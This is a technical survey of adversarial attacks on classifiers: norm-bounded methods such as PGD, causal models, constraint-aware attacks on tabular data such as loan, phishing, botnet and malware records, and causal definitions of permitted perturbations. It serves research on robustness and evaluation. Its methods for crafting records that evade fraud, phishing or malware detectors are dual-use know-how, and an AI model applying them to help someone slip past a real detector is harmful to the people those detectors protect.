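# Causally consistent adversarial examples

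## Adversarial examples and structural causal models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gets it wrong. Most methods for making one treat the features of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application, as if each could be changed independently. But some features depend on others. A debt-to-income ratio is calculated from debt and income, so an attack that raises the income without updating the ratio produces a record that no real applicant could have. To make a causally consistent adversarial example, the attacker chooses some features to change, and a causal model of the data supplies new values for every feature that depends on them. The idea combines research on attacks on neural networks with statistical research on cause and effect, two fields that developed separately.

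### Attacks within a norm budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network assign a wrong label of their choosing. On every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see. A classifier still labeled 51% of handwritten digits correctly after they added enough random noise to make the digits nearly unreadable, but it labeled none of the adversarial versions correctly, even though their distortion was about a sixteenth as large.

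*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to show why the direction of a change matters far more than its size. If the classifier adds up n features with weights of average size m, then moving every feature by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. This total grows with the number of features, and an image has thousands. The paper's "fast gradient sign method" applies the same step to a neural network, using the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction is) in place of the weights. At ε = 0.25, on images of digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

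Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation, and most later work has kept that form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the input, y its true label, θ the classifier's parameters, L the loss, δ the change and ε the budget. The L_p norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. For p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, for p = 2 the straight-line distance, and for p = ∞ the largest change to any one feature. A norm-bounded attack may choose any input in the ball of radius ε around x.

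The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. It repeats this process until the loss stops rising. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

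The same formula yields a defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from the altered inputs that PGD finds. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model on the main public leaderboard now reaches 75.28% against a set of four attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255. That model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Norm-bounded attacks are therefore still far from solved, even on the images for which researchers devised them.

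Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute its gradients, as PGD requires. In the transfer setting, the attacker lacks the parameters, so they build an attack against a substitute model and hope it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this across six digit classifiers and found that between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one also fooled another, depending on the pair. Some attackers can submit inputs to the target and see its outputs. In the query-free setting, which is the strictest, the attacker has neither these outputs nor a substitute model and can use only knowledge of the data. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this setting by assigning random values to variables selected using a causal graph.

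### Where a small change stops meaning a similar input

The L_p norm is a proxy for whether two inputs look the same, and for images there is a decent argument for using it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not respond to a change that the file format would have discarded. However, a slightly rotated photograph looks the same as the original but is far from it in norm, an objection that *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) repeats from earlier work on images. This failure is harmless because a small enough L_p ball around an image still contains only images that look like it, even though it misses some others that do.

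The imperceptibility argument is hard to apply to tabular data such as loan records. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Neither question has a sensible answer. A single ε for dollars, years and numbers of accounts is also meaningless until someone rescales the columns, and the choice of scale then determines which features the attacker can change.

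The main problem here is that columns depend on one another. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $20,000 has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40. If an attack raises the income to $52,000, the ratio should fall to about 0.385, but PGD does not enforce this and may leave the ratio unchanged or raise it. A feature-independent perturbation changes some features and leaves all others as they were, even those that depend on the changed features. Such a perturbation can violate these dependencies even if it is tiny in every norm.

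Researchers on tabular data have repeatedly objected that keeping an altered record close to the original is not enough. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) lists closeness as one of seven properties that an unnoticeable change should have. Another is respect for interdependencies between features, so a change to someone's age must come with a change to their age group. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a lender that caps loans at a percentage of income. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out more generally that an L_p limit preserves neither the correlations between features nor the boundaries between categories. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same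 objection, while accepting that the standard formula does keep the altered record close to the original.

One response, from Kireev and colleagues, is to stop requiring adversarial examples to resemble the original and limit the attacker's costs instead, since a fraudster who can get $2,000 past a detector instead of $200 will hardly care if the change is visible. That seems right about fraudsters, but putting a cost on each change doesn't determine what the rest of the record looks like afterwards. Working that out requires a model of how the features cause one another.

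### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

together with a probability distribution for the noise terms U. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop the framework. In his survey, Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, starts from a disease X and a symptom Y, with X = U_X and Y = βX + U_Y. Algebra allows anyone to turn the second equation round and write X in terms of Y, but that would suggest that symptoms bring on the disease. The sign ":=" blocks the move: the right-hand side produces the left. A graph carries the same information, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow only says that an influence may exist. The strong claims lie in the missing arrows, each of which rules a direct influence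 out.

The noise terms are exogenous, meaning that the other variables in the model do not influence them. They represent the factors affecting a variable that the modeller has left unexplained, which for someone's savings might include thrift, an inheritance or a sick parent. Noise in an SCM resembles a regression residual, but the fitting procedure makes a residual uncorrelated with the predictors, whereas the noise represents real circumstances that may well be correlated with other things.

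The graph's vocabulary comes from family trees. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether a borrower is in financial distress, which is the target. Losing a job can cause distress, so job loss is a parent of the target. Distress can cause a missed payment, so a missed payment is a child of the target. A failure in the bank's payment system can also cause a missed payment, so it is a co-parent, which means another direct cause of one of the target's children.

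The target's Markov blanket consists of its parents, children and co-parents. Once a predictor has the blanket, the remaining features add no information about the target, a standard result that Cai and colleagues use as the starting point of their theory. Co-parents are included because two independent causes become informative about each other once their common effect is observed. For example, a lender who sees a missed payment and then learns of a system failure has much less reason to suspect distress, even though the failure has nothing to do with anyone's finances. A well-trained classifier will therefore put weight on the co-parent, despite its having no causal link to the target.

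An intervention is a change that comes from outside the model. A hard intervention, written do(X = v), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value v. This removes the arrows into X, so its causes no longer affect it, but keeps the arrows out of X. An additive intervention keeps the equation and adds a shift Δ to its result, so X still responds to its causes. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, use both kinds to study recourse, which is advice on how to reverse an unfavorable automated decision. They observe that using the ordinary ε-ball implicitly assumes that features can change independently, and they build their own perturbation sets from additive interventions.

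### One applicant, three steps

An intervention by itself describes what would happen across a population, but an attacker starts from one record and needs its counterfactual. The counterfactual is the set of values that record would have had under the intervention, with its exogenous noise unchanged. Pearl's procedure for computing it has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. A two-variable model from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrates these steps, with income X₁ = U₁ and savings X₂ = X₁ + U₂. In this example, an applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 30, in thousands of dollars.

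1. Abduction works backwards from the record to the noise. U₁ = 50, and U₂ = 30 − 50 = −20.
2. Action changes the model. The attacker wants an income of 55, so do(X₁ = 55) replaces the first equation.
3. Prediction runs the equations forward with the old noise. Savings become 55 + (−20) = 35.

The counterfactual record is (55, 35). A feature-independent perturbation would have given (55, 30), which is possible, but in this model it belongs to a different applicant, whose other circumstances reduce savings by 25 instead of 20. The equation for the debt-to-income ratio has no noise term, however, so a record with the wrong ratio fits no applicant.

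The choice of intervention matters once the attacker intervenes on both variables. An additive shift of 5 to income and 0 to savings gives (55, 35) again, because savings still depend on income. The hard intervention do(X₁ = 55, X₂ = 30) gives (55, 30), because it removes the arrow from income to savings. A hard intervention on every feature can produce any record, so the causal model no longer constrains the attack.

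Abduction matters because what usually happens when income is 55 may differ from what would have happened in the case observed. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives the example of a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen, each decided by a fair coin. If someone intervenes to strike the match, fire follows half the time. Suppose instead that someone has seen no fire and asks whether striking the match would have started one. The observation rules out the case in which both were present. Only one of the three remaining, equally likely cases has oxygen, so the probability is one third. If the oxygen coin always copies the match coin, this probability drops to zero, although the intervention still produces fire half the time. Experimental data alone therefore cannot settle such questions, and one also needs the equations and the distribution of the noise.

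Getting a single number for the counterfactual in the savings example depended on three assumptions. One is that the graph has no cycles. If savings also raised income through interest, neither could be computed before the other, and the equations might have several solutions or none.

Another assumption is that no hidden common cause links the variables, so their noise terms are independent. Much of the error from a hidden cause enters when someone estimates the equations from data. In Pearl's disease model, with standardised variables, the covariance of X and Y equals β plus the covariance of the two noise terms. If the true effect β is 0.3 and a hidden cause adds 0.4, an analyst who assumes independence will estimate the effect as 0.7, and every counterfactual from that model will move the symptom more than twice as far as it should.

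The last assumption is that each equation is invertible in its noise, so that abduction can recover one exact value. Yes-or-no variables violate this assumption. Suppose an applicant opens a savings account whenever income plus U₂ exceeds 40, with U₂ spread evenly between −20 and 20. If someone earns 50 and has an account, we can infer only that U₂ is above −10. On an income of 35, the same person would have an account only if U₂ were above 5, which is true of half the values still possible. Parafita and Vitrià (2020), in *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs*, handle such cases by sampling noise values that fit the record and averaging over the results. This is reasonable, but an attack that must submit a single record still has to choose among several.

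An attacker who has a causal model still has to decide which variable to change and work out what else changes with it. Cai and colleagues call these problems "where to attack" and "how to attack", and built their method CADE (Counterfactual ADversarial Examples) around them. Solving the second means applying the calculation above to every descendant of the changed variable, which is called propagation. The first is difficult because changing a variable can also change the correct classification. For example, an applicant who actually earns more may be a better risk, in which case a classifier that changes its verdict has made no mistake.

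## How often attacks on separate features break the rules of the data

Suppose a loan applicant owes $18,000 and earns $60,000 a year, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. If an attacker raises the income to $72,000, the ratio has to become 0.25. PGD doesn't enforce that link, so it might leave the ratio at 0.30, or lower it to 0.20 if the classifier favors low ratios. Either way, a lender who divides the debt by the income will find the mistake.

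### Violation rates on five datasets

Zhou and colleagues counted rule violations while testing their own attack, LCSA (Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack), on five public datasets that come with explicit rules. When LCSA changes a feature, it uses a learned causal model to adjust the features that depend on it. In URL, which contains genuine and phishing web addresses, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. In CTU, which records network traffic with and without botnets, a packet can't exceed 1,500 bytes. On each dataset, they attacked five neural networks and measured the share of altered records that broke at least one rule.

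The table gives their averages over the five networks for six attacks. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* introduced Adv-VAE, which searches the internal representation of a generative model so that the altered records resemble real ones. MOEVA, CAPGD and CaFA are attacks designed for data with rules. Zhou and colleagues also tested a graph search called BF*, which broke rules slightly more often than PGD on every dataset.

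| Dataset | Rules | PGD | Adv-VAE | MOEVA | CAPGD | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 14 | 32.4% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 23.6% | 4.1% |
| LCLD (loans) | 9 or 10 | 58.5% | 45.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% | 52.1% | 22.6% |
| CTU (botnets) | 360 | 72.1% | 75.4% | 69.2% | 65.7% | 63.2% | 51.5% |
| WIDS (intensive care) | 30 or 31 | 45.6% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 34.6% | 42.3% | 13.1% |
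| Malware | 7 | 25.2% | 32.8% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 22.1% | 7.5% |

(The paper gives two different rule counts for LCLD and for WIDS.)

More than half of the loan records that PGD produced were impossible under the dataset's rules. LCSA broke rules less than half as often as any other method on four of the datasets, but on CTU its rate was only about 12 percentage points lower than CaFA's.

The comparison is less fair to CaFA and CAPGD than to PGD, because Zhou and colleagues examined each record before any repair step. PGD's only repair is to keep values within their ranges, so its rates fairly describe what it produces. CaFA normally ends by moving the record to one that satisfies its rules, and CAPGD corrects any equality it has broken. Their rates of 52.1% and 48.9% on the loan data therefore describe unfinished examples that nobody using those attacks would submit. The rates show how much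 the repair step has to correct, but they don't show that LCSA's finished examples are more valid than CaFA's.

The budget was also large. Zhou and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allowed a change of 0.5 in the L₂ norm, enough to move one feature by half its range or 25 features by a tenth each. When they allowed every feature to move by half its range, PGD's rate rose to 62.1% on the loans and 76.5% on CTU. A smaller budget would presumably break fewer inequalities, since a hostname much shorter than its address can grow a little and still be shorter, but it wouldn't help with equalities such as the one for the debt-to-income ratio.

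The rates also don't rank the datasets by how unrealistic the attacks on them are. A record that breaks one of CTU's 360 rules counts the same as one that breaks a hundred, and having so many rules makes it easier to break at least one. The malware data has only seven rules for 24,222 features, so its low rates may mostly reflect how few of its rules anyone has written down. A record that satisfies every listed rule may still be impossible, so all these rates are minimum estimates of how many records are unrealistic. They cover every attacked record, including those that failed to fool the classifier, so subtracting them from an attack's success rate doesn't give its rate of valid successes.

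Adv-VAE's rates are the most surprising in the table, because it is designed to keep altered records close to the distribution of the data, yet it broke rules more often than PGD on three of the five datasets. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* cites a similar finding by Stoian and colleagues, who found that up to 99% of the records from tabular generative models violated constraints. A generative model learns which values tend to occur together, so it can produce a ratio of 0.26 where the arithmetic requires 0.25, because both are typical values. LCSA has a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues attribute its remaining violations to the difficulty of approximating discrete logic with smooth learned equations.

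### Attacks that enforce the rules

Security researchers ran into the problem early because they need a program that still runs or a file that still opens, and a list of feature values is no use to them without one. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave it a general description. They distinguish the problem space, which contains the actual objects, from the feature space, which contains the numbers that a classifier receives. An attacker who wants to change the features x by δ has to alter the object itself, and the altered object must satisfy several constraints. It must still do its job, look plausible to a person, survive routine preprocessing, and result from changes that the attacker is able to make. Meeting these constraints usually changes other features as well. A call to a library function, for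 example, needs valid parameters and the code that the function depends on. The features of the finished object are therefore

x + δ + η

where η holds what Pierazzi and colleagues call the side-effect features. In the loan example, δ adds $12,000 to the income and η takes 0.05 off the ratio.

η can be compared to a projection. The attacker first finds the best point in feature space, then moves it to the nearest region that real objects can occupy, and η is the distance and direction of that second move. The second move doesn't follow a gradient, so it can help or hurt the attack. If the first point already had the highest confidence available under the looser constraints, the second move can only keep or lower that confidence. For software, an attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and the same added code can have different side effects in two programs. By contrast, anyone can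 easily calculate a ratio's new value before making the change.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the features exists under the corresponding feature constraints. If such a feature attack exists and the attacker can produce every permitted change to the features exactly, an attack on real objects must exist too. Images, unlike loan records, meet the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, so η is zero and PGD can safely ignore it. A classifier that withstands every change within a norm budget also withstands every valid change within that budget, but a successful PGD attack doesn't prove that a valid attack exists.

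*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) groups dependent features into families that must change together. At each step, the attack finds the feature to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. If that feature belongs to no family, the attack changes it alone, much as PGD would. Otherwise, it changes one representative of the family along the gradient and then recalculates the others. If the result is too far from the original record, it halves the step and repeats the update.

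FENCE supports rules that keep a value within a range, keep one feature between two multiples of another, require an average to lie between the minimum and the maximum, or hold a weighted sum constant. It also supports rules of the form xᵢ = xⱼ/xₖ, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and satisfies them by changing the numerator and recalculating the ratio. For the applicant above, it might lower the debt to $15,000 and set the ratio to 0.25.

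Every record that FENCE produces satisfies the rules built into it, and the attack can still succeed with a small change. In a test on a botnet detector, Chernikova and Oprea changed the verdict from malicious to benign by adding 12 network connections. However, for each new application, somebody has to define the feature families, choose a representative for each and write the functions that update the other features. Each step of the attack also follows the gradient of the representative alone, so the recalculated features may cancel part of the step's effect on the classifier.

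Thibault Simonetto and colleagues instead have the user state the rules and an optimiser find records that obey them. The datasets they prepared, which Zhou and colleagues reuse, have linear, nonlinear and if-then rules. An optimiser can handle such a rule once it has a number for how badly a record breaks it. For example, if a hostname has 20 characters and the whole address has 15, the violation is 5, and it falls to zero as the record becomes valid.

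According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Simonetto and colleagues developed two attacks along these lines and then combined them. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which varies a population of candidate records and keeps the best. It extends an earlier attack on credit scoring that balanced misclassification, the size of the change and the domain's constraints, and it balances such goals without manual tuning. It needs only the classifier's outputs. CAPGD is a version of PGD that adds penalties for constraint violations to the loss and repairs violated equality constraints. The combined attack runs CAPGD first because it is fast, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

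All of this assumes that someone knows the rules. CaFA, which Ben-Tov and colleagues published in 2024, finds them automatically by searching the data for denial constraints, database rules that forbid certain combinations of conditions. In a loan database, for example, it might find that no applicant is under 18 and has a mortgage. After a PGD-style attack, CaFA passes the record to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver changes the record so that it breaks none of the mined rules. CaFA also limits the number of features that change.

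Mining rules from data saves labor, but a pattern that happens to hold throughout one sample may become a rule that excludes real people, and a real dependency with a few exceptions may be missed. Zhou and colleagues raise the second problem, arguing that mining keeps a small set of high-confidence rules and misses many other relations among features. Hand-written rules can also be incomplete, and a solver enforces only the rules it is given.

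### Current practice

In early 2025, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* collected 53 studies that proposed attacks on tabular classifiers. Of these, 44 considered in some way whether the altered records were feasible. Most of the 44 covered the easier requirements, with 38 keeping values in the right format and range and 33 protecting features that an attacker can't change, such as a date of birth. Only 28 considered relations between features, and 13 covered all three requirements.

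Of those 28 studies, 19 enforced the relations explicitly, 14 with hand-written rules and five with rules extracted from the data. Thirteen, including some of those 19, used indirect methods, mostly generative models, which have a poor record of preserving such relations. About a third of all 53 studies therefore enforced stated relations between features, while 34 still used an L_p norm as part of the attack's objective.

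Benchmarks have started to penalise invalid examples. TabularBench, by Simonetto and colleagues, filters out examples that violate its constraints. Zhou and colleagues count invalid examples as correctly classified when computing robust accuracy, so an example that breaks a rule the benchmark checks does not count as a successful attack. Some researchers now consider validity when choosing an attack. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used CaFA for the tabular tests in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* because it "ensures input validity".

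*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses "valid" in a weaker sense. It describes an attack that needs only the classifier's decisions. Each proposed change alters one feature, favoring those that influence the prediction most, and leaves the others as they were. The validity check mainly covers ranges, whole numbers and permitted categories. An income of $72,000 with a ratio of 0.30 would pass this check, so the attack's success rate of over 90% is little evidence of how well it would work if the rest of the record had to change to match.

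Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much even these weaker checks matter. They attacked a decision-tree model that detects network intrusions from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the model's predictions on 1,000 records, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. When they added a final step that rounds whole-number features and leaves exactly one category active, the attack changed 42.9% of predictions, so nearly half of its apparent success had depended on badly formatted records.

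Their headline figure for the unrestricted attack is far lower, at 0.12%, because they multiply the 81.8% by a weight, about 1/700 here, that shrinks as the altered records move further from the originals. The 0.12% is therefore not the share of the attack's examples that were valid. The 42.9% is easier to interpret because it comes from running the corrected attack.

Attacks that respected the data weren't always weaker. A2PM, a method designed for tables that uses only combinations of categories found in the data, changed 89.2% of predictions, more than HopSkipJump did without restrictions. The choice of attack also greatly affected how robust the model appeared. Silva and colleagues give each model a robustness score out of 100, discounting implausible examples. In the worst case, this model scored 73 against the unrestricted attacks and 13 against those suited to tables, so testing it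 only with image attacks would have made it look fairly safe.

The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the test doesn't check relations between features, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work. In their distance measure, each change of category adds 2, and the penalty starts at about 4.03. Changing both the protocol and the connection state adds only 4, so the example keeps its full weight even if the new state can't occur in the new protocol. For example, a connection reset exists in TCP but not in UDP.

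### What a rule can express

Rules work best for definitions such as the debt-to-income ratio, where one equality catches every wrong value, but the equality doesn't determine which value to change. For example, a record with a debt of $18,000, an income of $72,000 and a ratio of 0.30 is inconsistent. Lowering the ratio to 0.25, raising the debt to $21,600 or returning the income to $60,000 would each fix it. A projection picks whichever fix is closest under its distance measure, which may undo the attacker's change or invent a debt that the applicant doesn't have.

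FENCE avoids this ambiguity by changing a representative feature first and then recalculating the others. The user chooses this order, because the equation doesn't specify a direction. ConAML, an attack on industrial control systems that the review also covers, similarly changes the independent variables and adjusts the dependent ones linearly. Both methods are close to propagation in a causal model, except that the user supplies the direction case by case.

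Most relations between columns are tendencies rather than definitions. Higher income tends to raise savings, but two people on the same salary can save very different amounts. The two-variable model predicted that the earlier applicant, with an income of 50 and savings of 30 (in thousands of dollars), would have savings of 35 if income rose to 55. An equality such as "savings equal income minus 20" would give the right answer here but reject nearly everyone else in the database. An inequality loose enough to admit all the real applicants, such as "savings can't exceed three times income", would also admit the record (55, 30), where savings haven't risen with income.

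That record is possible but belongs to a different applicant, which is clear only when it is compared with the original, (50, 30). The rules that these attacks enforce can't detect the fault because they apply only to the altered record.

The relation between income and savings also runs in one direction, from income to savings. If the applicant inherits 10, savings rise to 40 and the salary stays the same. A rule that keeps savings within a narrow band around income might reject that record, or "repair" it by increasing the salary. A tighter band makes these errors more likely, and a looser one allows (55, 30) again. A definition of causal consistency therefore has to refer to the original record and the direction in which changes pass between features, as well as the attacker's final values.

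## Definitions of a causally consistent perturbation

A norm-bounded attack may use any record within distance ε of the original, so defining the attack means defining the set of permitted records. Researchers have used structural causal models to redefine this set in three ways. The first limits the size of the intervention that produces the altered record. The second measures distance between people's noise terms while ignoring attributes such as gender. The third limits how much less probable the record may become. The resulting sets overlap substantially but are not identical.

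### Limiting the size of the intervention

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted recourse advice that would still work if an applicant's features turned out slightly different, so they needed a set of people similar to the applicant. Their counterfactual neighbourhood is

B(x) = { CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε }

where CF(x, Δ) is the counterfactual of record x under an additive intervention that shifts each feature's equation by its entry in Δ. The budget ε covers only the shifts. Whatever follows from them in other features is free.

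For a linear model, the set has a simple formula. Write the equations as x = Aᵀx + u, where the entry of A in row i and column j is the direct effect of feature i on feature j. After the intervention, the new record satisfies x′ = Aᵀx′ + u + Δ. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

x′ = x + (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹Δ

The matrix (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ equals I + Aᵀ + (Aᵀ)² + …, which adds up the effects along causal paths of every length. The sum stops because the graph has no cycles. If no feature affects any other, A is zero and the set is the ordinary ball.

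In the model where savings equal income plus noise, a shift of Δ₁ to income and Δ₂ to savings changes income by Δ₁ and savings by Δ₁ + Δ₂. To change income by a and savings by b, an attacker therefore needs Δ = (a, b − a). Take ε = 1 and straight-line distance, and consider two changes:

- Income falls by 0.7 and savings rise by 0.7. This change has length 0.99, so it lies inside the ordinary ball. But the lower income would have pulled savings down by 0.7, so the attacker has to push them up by 1.4. The required Δ is (−0.7, +1.4), with length 1.57, and the record is outside the counterfactual neighbourhood.
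- Income and savings both rise by 1. This change has length 1.41 and is outside the ordinary ball, but it needs only Δ = (1, 0), because the savings follow from the income. The record is on the edge of the counterfactual neighbourhood.

The neighbourhood in this example is an ellipse. It extends 1.62 from the original record when income rises by 0.85 and savings by 1.38, but only 0.62 in the direction where income rises and savings fall. It has the same area as the circle. The volumes are also equal for every linear model without cycles, in any number of dimensions, because the matrix (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ then has determinant 1. This attacker can therefore search a region of the same size as a norm-bounded attacker's but a different shape, and could do better or worse at the same ε depending on where the classifier is weak.

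The neighbourhood also contains some changes that look like the ones it was meant to rule out. Raising income by 0.5 while leaving savings unchanged needs Δ = (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71 and is well within the budget. In the model, this is two interventions, one that raises income and one that cancels the effect on savings. With a large enough ε, the neighbourhood includes any record. The definition therefore allows feature-independent perturbations, but they use more of the budget.

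When a causal relation is only a tendency, a definition that penalizes changes that go against it seems better than one that bans them. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) uses advice to lower one's income while increasing one's savings as an example of ignoring the causal dependency between the two. But people sometimes earn less and save more, perhaps because their rent has gone down.

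The definition permits all shifts up to size ε, which is wrong for exact relations. A debt-to-income ratio has no noise, so any nonzero shift to its equation produces a record with an arithmetic error. Anyone who applies the definition to such data has to fix the ratio's entry in Δ at zero by hand.

For nonlinear models, the shape of the neighbourhood varies from record to record. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate this with X₂ = X₁² + U₂. If X₁ is 0, raising it by 0.1 raises X₂ by 0.01, but if X₁ is 3, the same increase raises X₂ by 0.61. They conclude that the neighbourhood follows the local shape of the data and that the people in it are realistic, meaning the data contain enough similar people.

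This conclusion holds only if ε is small compared with the noise. Suppose that savings follow income so closely that U₂ is rarely more than 0.2 in either direction. A shift of 0.9 to savings alone is within a budget of 1, but the model would almost never generate the result. Their experiments rescale every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so that a budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 1.36 years in age on a census dataset. This gives the features the same spread, but the noise can still have a far smaller spread in a feature that its causes largely determine.

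### Counterfactual twins

When noise is additive, shifting an equation by Δ is the same as adding Δ to its noise term. The counterfactual neighbourhood is therefore a ball around the record's noise, mapped to the features by the structural equations. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) build on this idea in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, but also want to cover sensitive attributes such as gender or race, for which a shift of 0.3 has no meaning.

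One definition represents each person as a point in a semi-latent space, using the observed values of sensitive attributes and the noise terms of all other features. The causal adversarial perturbation set contains everyone within a chosen distance of the original person in this space. If there are no sensitive attributes and the noise is additive, this set is the same as the counterfactual neighbourhood.

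This definition differs in using a pseudometric to measure distance between values of a sensitive attribute. A pseudometric may assign distance zero to two different values. All values of a fully protected attribute are at distance zero from one another, so a person is at distance zero from their counterfactual twin, the record that the same person would have had with a different value of the attribute and the same noise.

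One of their examples has a sensitive attribute S, which is 0 or 1, and two other features:

X₁ = 2S + U₁
X₂ = S − X₁ + U₂

Suppose someone has S = 0, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.5. The equations give U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 1.5. Setting S to 1 and recomputing X₁ and X₂ with the same noise terms gives the twin, with X₁ = 3 and X₂ = −0.5. The twin is 2.45 away in feature space, so a norm-bounded attack with a budget of 1 cannot reach it. Changing S to 1 and leaving the other features alone gives a record only 1 away in feature space. But its noise terms are −1 and 0.5, so it is 2.24 away under the causal distance and describes someone in quite different circumstances.

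Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if the radius is smaller than the smallest positive distance between any two categories, the set is a union of separate pieces, one around each twin, and all the twins have the same set. A larger radius would let the attack change other categories too. Each piece is a neighbourhood like that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which only the continuous features receive shifts. As the radius shrinks to zero, only the twins are left.

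If the attribute isn't fully protected, switching it uses up part of the perturbation budget. With Euclidean distance, a budget of 1 and a distance of 0.6 for the switch, the piece around the twin has radius √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. A budget below 0.6 excludes the twin.

Keeping the observed value of a sensitive attribute also stops that attribute from responding to changes in its causes. Suppose that marital status is the sensitive attribute and depends on age. When the attack shifts someone's age, the model updates their income but not their marital status, because marital status is now a separate entry in the list. In effect, the model makes a hard intervention on the sensitive attribute and additive interventions on everything else.

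Setting the distance between twins to zero is also a decision about fairness, which can't be derived from a causal model. In the synthetic data that Ehyaei and colleagues generate from these equations, the chance of a positive label depends on X₁ + X₂, and is 82% for the person above and 92% for the twin. A classifier that treats the two differently fails the test, although it may be predicting well. A failure rate on this set therefore counts both unfairness and ordinary fragility, and only the parts of the set around the original records are comparable with a norm-bounded attack.

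### Limiting the loss of likelihood

The attack of Zhou and colleagues, LCSA, relies on the fact that an SCM assigns a probability density to every record. The density is the product, over all features, of the probability of the feature given its direct causes. Zhou and colleagues take the negative logarithm, L(x), as a "structural violation score", which is higher for less probable records. An altered record x̃ is permitted if it meets two conditions:

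L(x̃) − L(x) ≤ γ and ‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The number γ is the likelihood budget. The other condition is the ordinary norm budget, which LCSA keeps.

For additive Gaussian noise, we can rewrite the likelihood condition in terms of Δ. Let feature j have noise uⱼ in the original record and uⱼ + Δⱼ in the altered one, and let its noise have variance σⱼ². Each feature contributes its squared noise divided by 2σⱼ², plus a constant that cancels, so the condition becomes

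Σⱼ [(uⱼ + Δⱼ)² − uⱼ²] / 2σⱼ² ≤ γ

For an average record, whose noise terms are all zero, this condition simplifies to Σⱼ Δⱼ²/σⱼ² ≤ 2γ. It limits the same shifts as the counterfactual neighbourhood does, but measures each one in standard deviations of its own noise. If every σⱼ is 1 and γ is 0.5, the condition gives exactly the counterfactual neighbourhood with ε = 1.

The table applies this to an average applicant in the income and savings model. Income has a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give the rise in the violation score when the standard deviation of the noise in savings is 1 and when it is 0.1.

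| Change in income, savings | Length of change | Required Δ | Length of Δ | Rise in score (noise 1) | Rise in score (noise 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7, +0.7 | 0.99 | −0.7, +1.4 | 1.57 | 1.23 | 98.2 |
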